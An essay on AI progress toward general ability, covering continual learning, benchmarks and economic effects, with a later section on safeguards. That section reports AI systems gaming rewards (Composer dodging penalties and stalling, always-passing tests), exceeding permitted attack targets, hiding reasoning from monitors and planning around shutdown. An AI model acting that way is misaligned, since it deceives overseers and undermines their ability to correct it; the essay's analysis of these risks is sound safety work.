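The saxophone example favours Patel's argument because much of playing the instrument is hard to put into words. Office work depends more on facts that can be written down, such as who has to approve a payment. A language model is also more like an experienced doctor covering for a colleague after reading the patients' files than like a beginner. Such a doctor can do useful work on the first day, but will miss things that someone who has known the patients for years would notice. Searching the files helps only if the doctor realises there is something to look for.

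The other substitute is retraining. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes developers updating models centrally every few weeks or months. That is probably frequent enough to cover a new tax law, which affects everyone and which the developer can find on the web. Retraining is less useful for learning one client's habits, which the developer may never see. If "the system" is taken to include the developer's staff and computers, it does keep learning, but only with people's help.

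### Cursor's frequent updates

The company behind the code editor Cursor has made the interval between updates very short. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how it learns from whether people accept its suggestions. In a simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

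$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should speak up only when p is above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting the next round of data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives about 1.01, so people accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. This is a real improvement, but it looks more like learning when to keep quiet than learning to write better code.

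Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release a new version every five hours, once tests show that it hasn't got worse. In trials, users were 2.28% more likely to keep Composer's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. At another point, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor's engineers noticed both habits and changed the reward. If a model learned continually on one person's computer, there might be nobody watching for such behavior.

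Javed counts Cursor's models as examples of continual learning but calls the method very inefficient. Each update pools data from thousands or even millions of people, and he wants to teach his own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people". Cursor needs data from many people because the feedback is so noisy that only large batches produce progress.

If two companies in the delivery model want opposite things, a pooled update to a single weight settles on a compromise that suits neither, which supports Javed's objection. A possible answer is to add a second weight and an input identifying the company, so that one model can serve both. Context can provide that input, so shared weights plus a description of each company's preferences may give Javed most of what he wants, if somebody can write the preferences down. If nobody can, separate weights look more attractive.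 Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and a start-up called Engram wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights, to give it a long-serving employee's knowledge of the company, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*.

### A test that would separate the two views

Cursor's comparison of newer and older versions of its models shows that learning from users helps, but not whether good notes would have helped as much. To find out, researchers could give two copies of one model the same job for a year, at a business whose records are in nobody's training data. One copy would keep its weights fixed and rely on notes, while the other would have the same notes but also update its weights, only from its own work. New hires would do the job too. The two copies would need the same experience and computing budget, and the tasks should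 stay equally difficult, so that a rising score means learning.

If Sutton is right, the copy with fixed weights will improve for a few weeks and then level off, while the copy that updates its weights keeps getting better. If context is a good enough substitute for updating the weights, the two will improve together. They could also tie because the updating algorithm was poor, so the comparison with people matters more. If the fixed-weight copy kept up with people all year, that would show that this job, at least, doesn't require learning in the weights.

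Halfway through, the business should change some of its rules and keep others. A copy that keeps applying an abolished rule, despite a note about the change, has the problem Javed describes, and one that stops following the rules still in force has forgotten them. Every month the researchers could train a throwaway duplicate of the updating copy on an unfamiliar language, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with Vietnamese, to check whether it still learns as fast as it did in January.

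## Whether success in mathematics carries over to ordinary work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", and very few people are paid to prove theorems. The proofs of 2026 therefore count towards AGI under that definition only if the same systems can also do the work of accountants, sales managers and electricians. Richard Sutton's distinction gives a reason to doubt that they can. In mathematics and games, the rules determine the result of each step, so an agent only has to plan, whereas elsewhere it has to learn the consequences of its actions.

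The difference shows up in the sum an agent uses to compare actions:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Q is the value of taking action a in situation s, and r, γ and V are the reward, discount and value function from earlier sections. P is the probability that the action leads to a new situation s′. The rules of chess or formal proof specify P, so a computer can look millions of moves ahead without acting in the world, but an agent working in a business is not given P.

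Suppose a shop stands to gain $100 from a discount if its regular customers respond and to lose $50 if they don't. If a model estimates a 60% chance that they respond, the expected gain is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = $40. If the true chance is 30%, the shop loses $5 on average. Reasoning for longer from the same estimate gives $40 again, and only somebody's experience of discounts can correct the estimate. In his interview with Sequoia, Sutton used the investors in front of him as an example. He said he cared what was going on in their minds and couldn't learn that from synthetic data.

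A language model has been trained on text about many discounts, so its P for shops in general may be quite good. It is much less likely to have information about this particular shop.

Tasks also differ in whether a program can check the result. Those whose consequences can be deduced from rules are often checkable too, but a task can have one property without the other. An agent that installs software on an unfamiliar computer can't deduce what will happen, yet a program can test whether the software runs. Conversely, judging a philosophical argument requires no experiment, but no program can mark the judgment. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only a checkable result, so developers can use it to train models on some tasks whose consequences they can't write down as rules.

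### Office work through a screen

The tests closest to an office job show steady improvement and a lot of failure. OpenAI published these scores with Astra:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Complete tasks in ordinary desktop software, using the screen | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete long professional tasks from a range of fields | 53.6% | 59.3% |
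| AutomationBench | Carry out business workflows that involve several applications | 18.1% | 41.4% |

The OSWorld score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it isn't the share of tasks that Astra completed. A model that got 70% of the way through every task would score about 70% without finishing any. OpenAI also used only the tasks that work without internet access. But Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation, compared with 75 for Sol, and its AutomationBench score was more than double Sol's.

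A system that can settle decades-old conjectures can still fail at workflows, and one likely reason is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 96% of the time completes only 44% of 20-step workflows. At 99% per step, it completes 82%. Errors also accumulate in long proofs, but a proof checker can identify the bad step and let the model try again. Office work rarely has such a check, and trying again doesn't recall an invoice already sent to the wrong customer.

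### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing the charter's definition, because it uses paid jobs. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 verified freelancers. The projects include architecture, animation, data analysis and audio. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

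The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched. Eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, or about 39 of the 240 projects, and the runner-up scored 8.3%. Those figures predate Astra. They also don't measure the models alone, because the newer models ran with stronger harnesses, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

An agent that equals the professional on 16% of projects is a long way from outperforming people at most work, even without counting work that can't be done remotely. But that share rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, doubling about every three months. It can't keep doubling at that rate for even a year, because it would pass 100%, but a few more doublings would change the conclusion for this kind of work.

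### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. For each model it fits a curve of roughly this form:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p is the model's chance of success, and β controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually works several times faster than the person.

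*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found that models including Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. That doesn't mean the models finish such tasks reliably. Suppose a model succeeds on half of 40-hour tasks, and its odds of success are inversely proportional to task length. It would then succeed on 80% of 10-hour tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. An employer who wants work done without checking it cares most about the 99% level, which METR doesn't report because measuring it would take many more tasks.

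Two recent reanalyses suggest the trend is sounder than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

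The larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives several reasons why an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do a day of somebody's job. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. They are also self-contained, so the fair comparison is with a new hire or an outside contractor who knows nothing about the project. In a 2025 study, METR gave agents 18 real issues from two large software projects, which had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. Follow-up work of this kind found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran tests on it.

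OpenAI's records of its own staff show that its agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That puts the 50% horizon in real research work at two or three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is compatible with these figures, because an agent can do some tasks of that length and fail most of them.

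In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds an even wider gap at 80% reliability. He estimates from benchmark trends that the best model in September should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam is right that people should prefer data from real work, but the 80% figure may exaggerate the problem. Some requests are impossible because a file is missing or the idea was wrong. If a fifth of requests were like that, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time at any task length, and even a perfect agent would appear to have almost no horizon at that success rate. Impossible requests affect the gap at 50% less, and that gap is still more than tenfold.

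### Work that needs judgement

METR's update also included tasks that a program can't mark. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's own staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The full title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

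Weak results like these don't mean that models have stopped improving at such work, though Benjamin Todd thinks people often assume they do. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) cites a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments. Models' scores on it have moved steadily closer to experts' scores and would match them in early 2028 if the trend continued. On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed nothing in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Another benchmark is meant to measure research taste by having a model design experiments, for example to find the best way to fine-tune another model for a task. A model with better taste needs less computing to reach the same result, and scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026. This is closer to real research than rating arguments, although the model is still given the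 goal. Todd thinks that verifiability is a matter of degree, and that the usual training methods therefore still work on tasks that are harder to verify but take longer.

The legal results support Todd, and so does the Remote Labor Index, which depends entirely on human graders. But it is easier to build a benchmark for rating other people's arguments than for producing good ones, and METR's failed evaluations involved producing them. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills.

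In forecasting, nobody knows the rules that determine events, but anyone can eventually check whether a forecast was right. Professional forecasters beat AI bots in the 2024 rounds of a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, but those results are too old to show how today's models compare.

If bots can match professional forecasters, that counts against Sutton's claim that language models can predict only what a person would say. A bot that good would need a useful model of at least part of the world, however it acquired that model. But a forecaster doesn't have to act. Predicting whether a company will miss its sales target is different from working out which of six changes would help it meet the target, and a manager sees the result of only the change she tries. The contests also supply well-defined questions, while in many jobs a large part of the work is deciding what to ask.

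### Robots and cars

None of the tests in OpenAI's launch tables involves a robot or a vehicle. If the charter's "most economically valuable work" includes construction, cleaning and nursing, those tests leave out much of the work the definition covers.

Driving shows that a learning system can do a physical job well. AGI Society lists Waymo's comparison of its driverless taxis with human drivers among the relevant benchmarks. The 2025 paper covers 56.7 million miles, over which the taxis had fewer crashes causing injuries than human drivers would be expected to have. No rulebook gives the consequences of every move in traffic, so this is evidence that AI can succeed where the rules aren't fixed.

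Automating driving took a great deal of work specific to that occupation, though, including work on simulators that Javed says engineers have to keep correcting. A company can fund that work for driving. It's harder to imagine repeating it for plumbing, hairdressing and hundreds of other trades, and a general system shouldn't need separate work for each one.

Household robots are further behind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The forecast is quite optimistic, but it also suggests that robots are far from doing most manual work today.

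METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the time-horizon method beyond software to computer use and self-driving, with less detailed data. It reports similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If so, the week-long horizon in software is weak evidence of what AI can do in a hospital.

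### Why the economy has changed so little

The measured economic effects are small so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* found no evidence of economic transformation as of May in seven of the 12 signs it tracked. In S&P Global's *AI impact on employment 2026*, the share of businesses reporting that AI had reduced their workforce was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting that AI had increased it. That figure counts businesses, not jobs, so it could reflect many small cuts or a few large ones.

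None of this proves that the systems are incapable, because an economy can take years to adopt technology that is already available. Use is growing. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual Codex users who aren't developers rose 137-fold after August 2025. But companies have to decide who may use a new model and with which data, and at launch Astra was switched off for large organisations until an administrator enabled it.

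Checking is probably a bigger obstacle. If a task takes a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and somebody needs c hours to check the result and starts again when it's wrong, the expected time is

$$c + (1-p)\,T$$

Delegating a task to an agent saves time only if checking the result takes less time than the agent's success rate multiplied by the time the worker would need to do the task alone. For a three-hour task, with OpenAI's success rate of 46% and 45 minutes of checking, the expected time is 0.75 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.4 hours, if the worker redoes failed attempts. That saves 21%. If checking takes an hour and a half, doing the job alone is faster. With a success rate of 95% and 45 minutes of checking, the saving is 70%. An agent can therefore improve for a long time with little effect on output before the effect becomes large quite quickly. Mathematics had an early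 advantage here as well, because a proof checker reduces checking time to almost zero.

The formula may also explain why an impressive demonstration changes little by itself. Arvind Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in July that no laboratory milestone "will suddenly put us all out of work", as he recounts in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). His one exception to this general picture of gradual change was that AI might begin to improve itself.

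### Whether AI research is more like mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of human-level AI in every field by 2030 depends on that exception. He accepts that AI can't yet do ordinary work. In his replies to critics, he says GPT-6 is still a narrow intelligence that can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He argues that AI can get from mathematics to ordinary work indirectly, by first becoming very good at AI research, which will then produce systems that can do everything else.

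Patel thinks AI research suits today's models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes the model better, and can measure that. For example, pretraining has improved if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. Patel also thinks many advances come from combining existing ideas. Researchers had identified the main ingredient of the transformer, the network design behind language models, before the 2017 paper that introduced it, and a friend of his argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

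He also has evidence that the process has begun. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

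The best objection came from a reader, Cindy Wu. She argued that somebody has to define a metric before a machine can improve it, and that most of the work of building AGI is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game. Patel answered that good general measures already exist, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model that knows nothing later than 1700 could work out general relativity.

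His first example fits his argument poorly. Astra learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed, but it still can't edit his videos. Those games are tiny, and a long commercial game would be a better measure, but someone has to know which measures to trust. METR gave models almost the same task when it asked them to design evaluations, and none of the results was useful. For now, that result supports Wu, at least on the part of AI research that consists of deciding what to measure.

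Patel has a better answer about data. He and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating synthetic examples. Machine-learning researchers can do this without being experts in law or medicine, so an AI that matched those researchers presumably could too.

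Erdil expects a longer wait for full automation, with a median date of 2040, because he doubts that AI could keep improving itself through many orders of magnitude. In that scenario, better AI does research more efficiently with the same chips and roughly the same data, which produces still better AI. He puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20% and thinks the evidence is too thin to go higher.

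A toy model shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose AI research doubles the efficiency of AI, and using the improved AI for more research leads to r further doublings, each of which leads to r more. The total number of doublings is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

as long as r is below 1. If r is 0.5, the process stops after two doublings, a fourfold gain. If it's 0.9, there are ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, and if it's 1 or more, nothing in the model stops it. A modest difference in r therefore separates a good year from an explosion. Better algorithms don't create more chips, and experiments need chips, which is a reason to think r might be low. METR's finding that progress has doubled in speed can't settle the matter, because Anthropic's researchers have had more computing power as well as better AI.

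Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil and co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that weaknesses such as needing too much data will then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games. Such an AI will have gone well beyond ARC Prize's twenty-minute puzzles, but Erdil doesn't think it will be close to doing everybody's job.

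## The case for safeguards before release

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about when AI will be able to do everybody's job, but companies have to decide now how to release the systems they already have. When Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award in March 2025, Barto told the *Financial Times* that giving software to millions of people without safeguards is poor engineering, according to heise online's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments*. Safeguards here are the tests, limits, monitoring and shutdown mechanisms that prevent or contain harm. Barto compared the companies to engineers who build a bridge and, as TechSpot puts it, test it by opening it to the public.

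Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* reports that Barto and Sutton both thought current fears about AI were overblown, and that Barto expected AI to improve many parts of life, "assuming sufficient caution is taken". Companies that build huge data centres and then charge people to use the software have a reason to release it early, and Barto said this was "not the motive that I would subscribe to". Sutton also criticised the race between companies, but in *The future of AI* (2026) he argues against centralised control based on fear or safety.

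The comparison with a bridge is fair about who bears the risk, because drivers can't inspect a bridge and people who use a chatbot can't inspect its training. A flaw in a model is worse in that every copy has it, since all copies share the same weights. But civil engineers can calculate whether a bridge will hold before anyone crosses it, because they know how steel behaves under a load. Nobody has an equivalent theory for neural networks, so developers rely mostly on tests. A chatbot's typical mistake is also much less serious than a bridge collapse. Barto's principle therefore supports much heavier safeguards for an agent that can move money than for one that suggests recipes.

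TechSpot is wrong to add that no AI company tries to mitigate the harm its technology does. OpenAI had outside experts test Astra, gave it to a limited set of organisations first, and runs classifiers that stop an agent when its actions look unauthorised. The useful question now is whether these safeguards are good enough for what the system can do.

### Why the argument doesn't depend on AGI

The expected harm from a released system is roughly

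$$H = N \times p \times c$$

where N is the number of uses, p is the chance that a use goes wrong, and c is the average cost when it does. Suppose a program that pays invoices handles 10 million a month, gets one in 10,000 wrong, and each mistake costs $200. It makes 1,000 mistakes a month, costing $200,000, and it could do this without being able to do anything else. Barto can therefore ask for safeguards while doubting that AGI is a useful goal at all.

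People give a more general system more kinds of work and access to more accounts, which raises both N and c. Whether Astra is AGI therefore has some bearing on how strong its safeguards should be, but its specific abilities are a better guide, because an attacker could use them even if Astra failed a test of generality such as the coffee test. OpenAI says that Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework for dangerous abilities. In one test of whether it could exploit recent software flaws, Astra found and used two that nobody had known about.

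### What Barto said in Beijing

Barto gave a keynote by video link on 12 June 2026 at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026) says he warned about the risks of misspecified reward signals. Two other accounts don't mention a safety warning. The organiser's announcement, carried by Barchart (2026), describes his subject as the implications of "interaction-driven intelligence" for the next generation of AI, and 闫's *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (2026) reports that Barto expects reinforcement learning to be central to truly autonomous, self-improving systems.

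A single second-hand summary is weak evidence of what he said, but this one fits his earlier interview with Brodsky, in which he said designers must specify rewards carefully so that a system doesn't produce something "really unexpected and possibly problematic". If he is right that future autonomous systems will depend on RL, the specific ways RL goes wrong will matter more than they do now.

### Learning by trying things

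Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that an RL agent can choose what to try in very sophisticated ways, but each trial has to be "blind", meaning its outcome isn't completely known beforehand. Otherwise the agent could never discover anything. Better engineering therefore can't remove all uncertainty about the consequences of what the agent tries.

Suppose an agent is learning to manage a company's server. It has 50 commands, one of which deletes the backups, and it picks a command at random one time in ten. It will randomly pick the delete command about once every 500 steps, so there is a 63% chance that it does so at least once in its first 500 steps. The agent loses some reward when this happens and learns to avoid the command, but if it is training on the real server instead of in a simulator, the company has already lost its backups.

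Simulators are the obvious remedy, and Barto told Brodsky that they also run much faster than physical experience. But they can leave out conditions that cause failures in practice. A robot that learned to walk on a simulated floor may still fall on a real one, and Barto pointed out that the fall can damage the robot.

Language models have an advantage here because they learn from their training text that deleting backups is usually a bad idea. Their weights also normally stay fixed in use, so any reinforcement learning has happened before release. They can still explore in a looser sense, because an agent tries another approach when its first one fails. If the task is impossible by permitted means, the agent may try something its user never authorised.

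The agents Sutton wants to build would carry more of this risk because they would keep exploring after release, and their weights would soon differ from the ones anyone had tested. Cursor deals with this by testing each new version of Composer before release, which is practical for one shared model but would be much harder for a million separate ones. Sutton and Barto wrote in their textbook that the safety of RL applications "deserves careful attention", a line TurnTrout quotes.

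### A reward that measures the wrong thing

An agent that never breaks anything while exploring can still learn the wrong behaviour. Barto's 2019 article explains that the critic, his term for whatever produces the reward, can work without information about the right action, or even about what the agent did. A film critic, for example, could rate a film by watching only the audience's reaction. This is a great strength of RL, because people can reward a result they don't know how to produce. But if two methods give the critic the same observations, it can't distinguish between them.

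In Silver and Sutton's fitness example, the agent's reward depends on measurements such as the user's steps and sleep. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, points out that the agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. To put invented numbers on his example, suppose the daily reward is one point for every 1,000 recorded steps plus one point for every hour of sleep:

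| Plan | Steps taken | Steps recorded | Hours of sleep | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest an evening walk | 8,000 | 8,000 | 7 | 15 |
| Nag the user into running before dawn | 14,000 | 14,000 | 5 | 19 |
| Put the tracker on a paint shaker | 2,000 | 60,000 | 7 | 67 |

The paint shaker scores highest by far, even though the user gets the least exercise. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The dawn run shows a milder form of the same problem. The formula treats 1,000 extra steps as making up for an hour of lost sleep, which nobody intended.

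Training would then reinforce the trick. If an agent makes eight attempts, seven with evening walks and one with a paint shaker, the formula DeepSeek used to train R1 gives the paint shaker attempt an advantage of about +2.65 and each walk about −0.38. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to use the paint shaker again.

A flaw like this can go unnoticed while the agent is weak. If there are 1,000 possible plans and only one exploits the tracker, an agent that tries ten of them at random will miss it 99% of the time, and the reward will seem to work well. An agent that can consider all 1,000 will find it. Developers therefore can't assume a reward that worked for the last model will work for the next one.

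This has happened in practice. Byrnes mentions an agent in a boat-racing game that scored points by going in circles while on fire. Similarly, an agent rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests can earn the full reward by replacing the tests with ones that always pass.

Barto told Brodsky that using several rewards instead of one could be important, and that different parts of the brain probably receive different signals. A separate reward for a lower resting pulse would help the fitness agent, because a paint shaker can't lower a user's pulse. But somebody would still have to decide how much sleep a user should give up for a lower pulse, and a cleverer agent might find a trick that satisfies both measures. Barto said of making AI systems follow human values, "I don't have a prescription for it."

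### Byrnes's objection to user feedback

Silver and Sutton answer that the neural network that calculates the reward would adjust to the user's complaints. After a month with the paint shaker, the user would be no fitter and would complain. The network might then learn to count steps only when the user's pulse rises. The reward for using the paint shaker would fall to 7, while the walk would still earn 15.

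Silver has used the same idea to answer a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips covers the world with them. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, he says a system with the overall goal of supporting human well-being would notice people's distress and change course. He didn't claim to have the answers, and said making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes, who works full-time on the alignment of RL agents, objects that the user's feedback is another measurement an agent can manipulate. The agent could force the user to give good ratings, or show the user a flattering fitness chart. He argues that if every reward the network can choose has some flaw of this kind, a sophisticated way of choosing between them doesn't help.

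The scheme would probably correct the tricks that users notice and reinforce the ones they miss. With a weak agent, users and developers would notice most tricks. Developers already train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while, but to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee that the programmers will switch it off. The agent would then plan around this, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch.

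Even a perfect reward might not be enough to make an agent safe. The agents that Sutton describes choose plans using a value function, and its estimates can be wrong in situations unlike those in training. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug because they have learned to value not being addicted, even though the drug would be highly rewarding. Some alcoholics go further and take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their own reward. This is admirable in a person, but a programmer would have good reason to worry about an agent that edited the reward it was given.

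One way to limit the danger is to reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. An agent would then have little reason to gather money or power for later. Byrnes accepts that this might help, but it would also sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton consider a main benefit of learning from experience.

Byrnes has shown that the published sketch is inadequate, and Silver more or less concedes this. Byrnes hasn't shown that no good reward exists, and he thinks one probably does. His argument applies to future agents that learn mainly from reward. He is less worried about current language models because they get most of their behaviour from human text, and most humans care about other people to some degree. If he is right, Ineffable Intelligence's plan to do without human data would remove a safeguard as well as a source of knowledge.

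### Reward reports

In 2022, Tom Zick and other researchers proposed that developers publish "reward reports", which record what a system is optimising and why its designers chose that. The designers revise the report as the system changes. The Berkman Klein Center's *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* quotes the researchers' argument that policymakers need new mechanisms to match the risks of reinforcement learning systems, instead of allowing those systems to "unilaterally reshape human domains".

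For the fitness agent, the report would state that the reward counts steps recorded by a tracker, not steps taken. A reader might then realize, before any agent did, that a paint shaker could make the tracker record steps nobody took. The designers could also commit to checking recorded steps against a monthly fitness test and changing the reward if the two diverged.

A report written before release can list only the tricks that somebody has already imagined, so the revisions matter more than the first version. Such a revision might resemble Cursor's account of Composer, which describes how the model exploited its reward and what the engineers changed. OpenAI's account of Astra's training is too brief for an outsider to work out the same things. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their rewards secret, but they could show a report to a regulator or an independent tester without publishing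 it.

### How often current models misbehave

In a 2025 reply to a commenter, Byrnes predicted that the big AI companies would soon correct the lying and cheating of reasoning models such as o3, without needing any new ideas. OpenAI, at least, seems to have made a lot of progress, judging by its launch figures for Astra. In one test, OpenAI gave several models computer tasks that were especially likely to provoke misbehaviour, and recorded how often each model caused a bad outcome. GPT-6 Astra did so in 2.4% of cases, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the highest rate, 22.0%. The rates for Anthropic's models were 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Opus 5 and 18.3% for the older Fable 5.

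The highest rate is about nine times the lowest, and both belong to OpenAI's models, so a model's maker is a poor guide to its behavior. OpenAI ran this test itself, without the extra protections its customers normally get, and the rates in everyday use could be quite different. Still, the results give Barto's complaint some support, because customers were already using Sol when OpenAI published this comparison.

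Astra improved even more on a test that OpenAI designed after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, and Astra did so in 0%.

OpenAI also repeated the test on computer tasks with Auto-Review, a separate check that can block an agent's actions. Sol's failure rate fell by about four-fifths, to 4.3%, but Astra's fell by only a quarter, to 1.8%. If Auto-Review had caught the same share of Astra's failures as of Sol's, Astra's rate would have been about 0.5%. The failures that remain in a better-behaved model may be the hardest for a reviewer to recognise. A company therefore can't work out how well two safeguards work together by multiplying their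 separate failure rates.

### Reading a model's reasoning

OpenAI also monitors the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. If that reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, penalising the model for it during training might seem sensible.

But a penalty for writing about shortcuts would be another misspecified reward, because the developer wants the model to take fewer of them. The model could avoid the penalty by taking the same shortcuts without mentioning them. That would be worse than an ordinary failure, because the written reasoning would become less reliable for detecting shortcuts, and anyone who looked only at that reasoning would see an improvement.

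Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring even without such a penalty. In tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. It attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps, which is otherwise an improvement. Astra still seems to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, so monitoring should work best when a plan is long and complicated. But a short harmful action, such as deleting a folder, may need very little reasoning.

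### What a thousand clean tests can show

A score of 0% means less than it seems to, because a rare failure may not appear in a limited number of trials. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

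A model that completes 1,000 trials without failing could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 failures over 100 million uses. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials can't rule out 300,000. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass the same test about 90% of the time, and would then fail about 10,000 times in 100 million uses.

More testing lowers the limit, but slowly. To bring it down to 100 failures in 100 million uses, a company would need about 3 million trials without a failure. It would also have to start counting again whenever it changed the weights, because the earlier trials tested a different model.

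The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. If testers choose situations that provoke bad behaviour, as OpenAI did, a clean record is more reassuring than the formula suggests, because most everyday tasks are less likely to provoke it. But attackers will look for situations the testers missed. The formula also does not account for the kind of agent Byrnes fears, which would behave well whenever it suspected a test.

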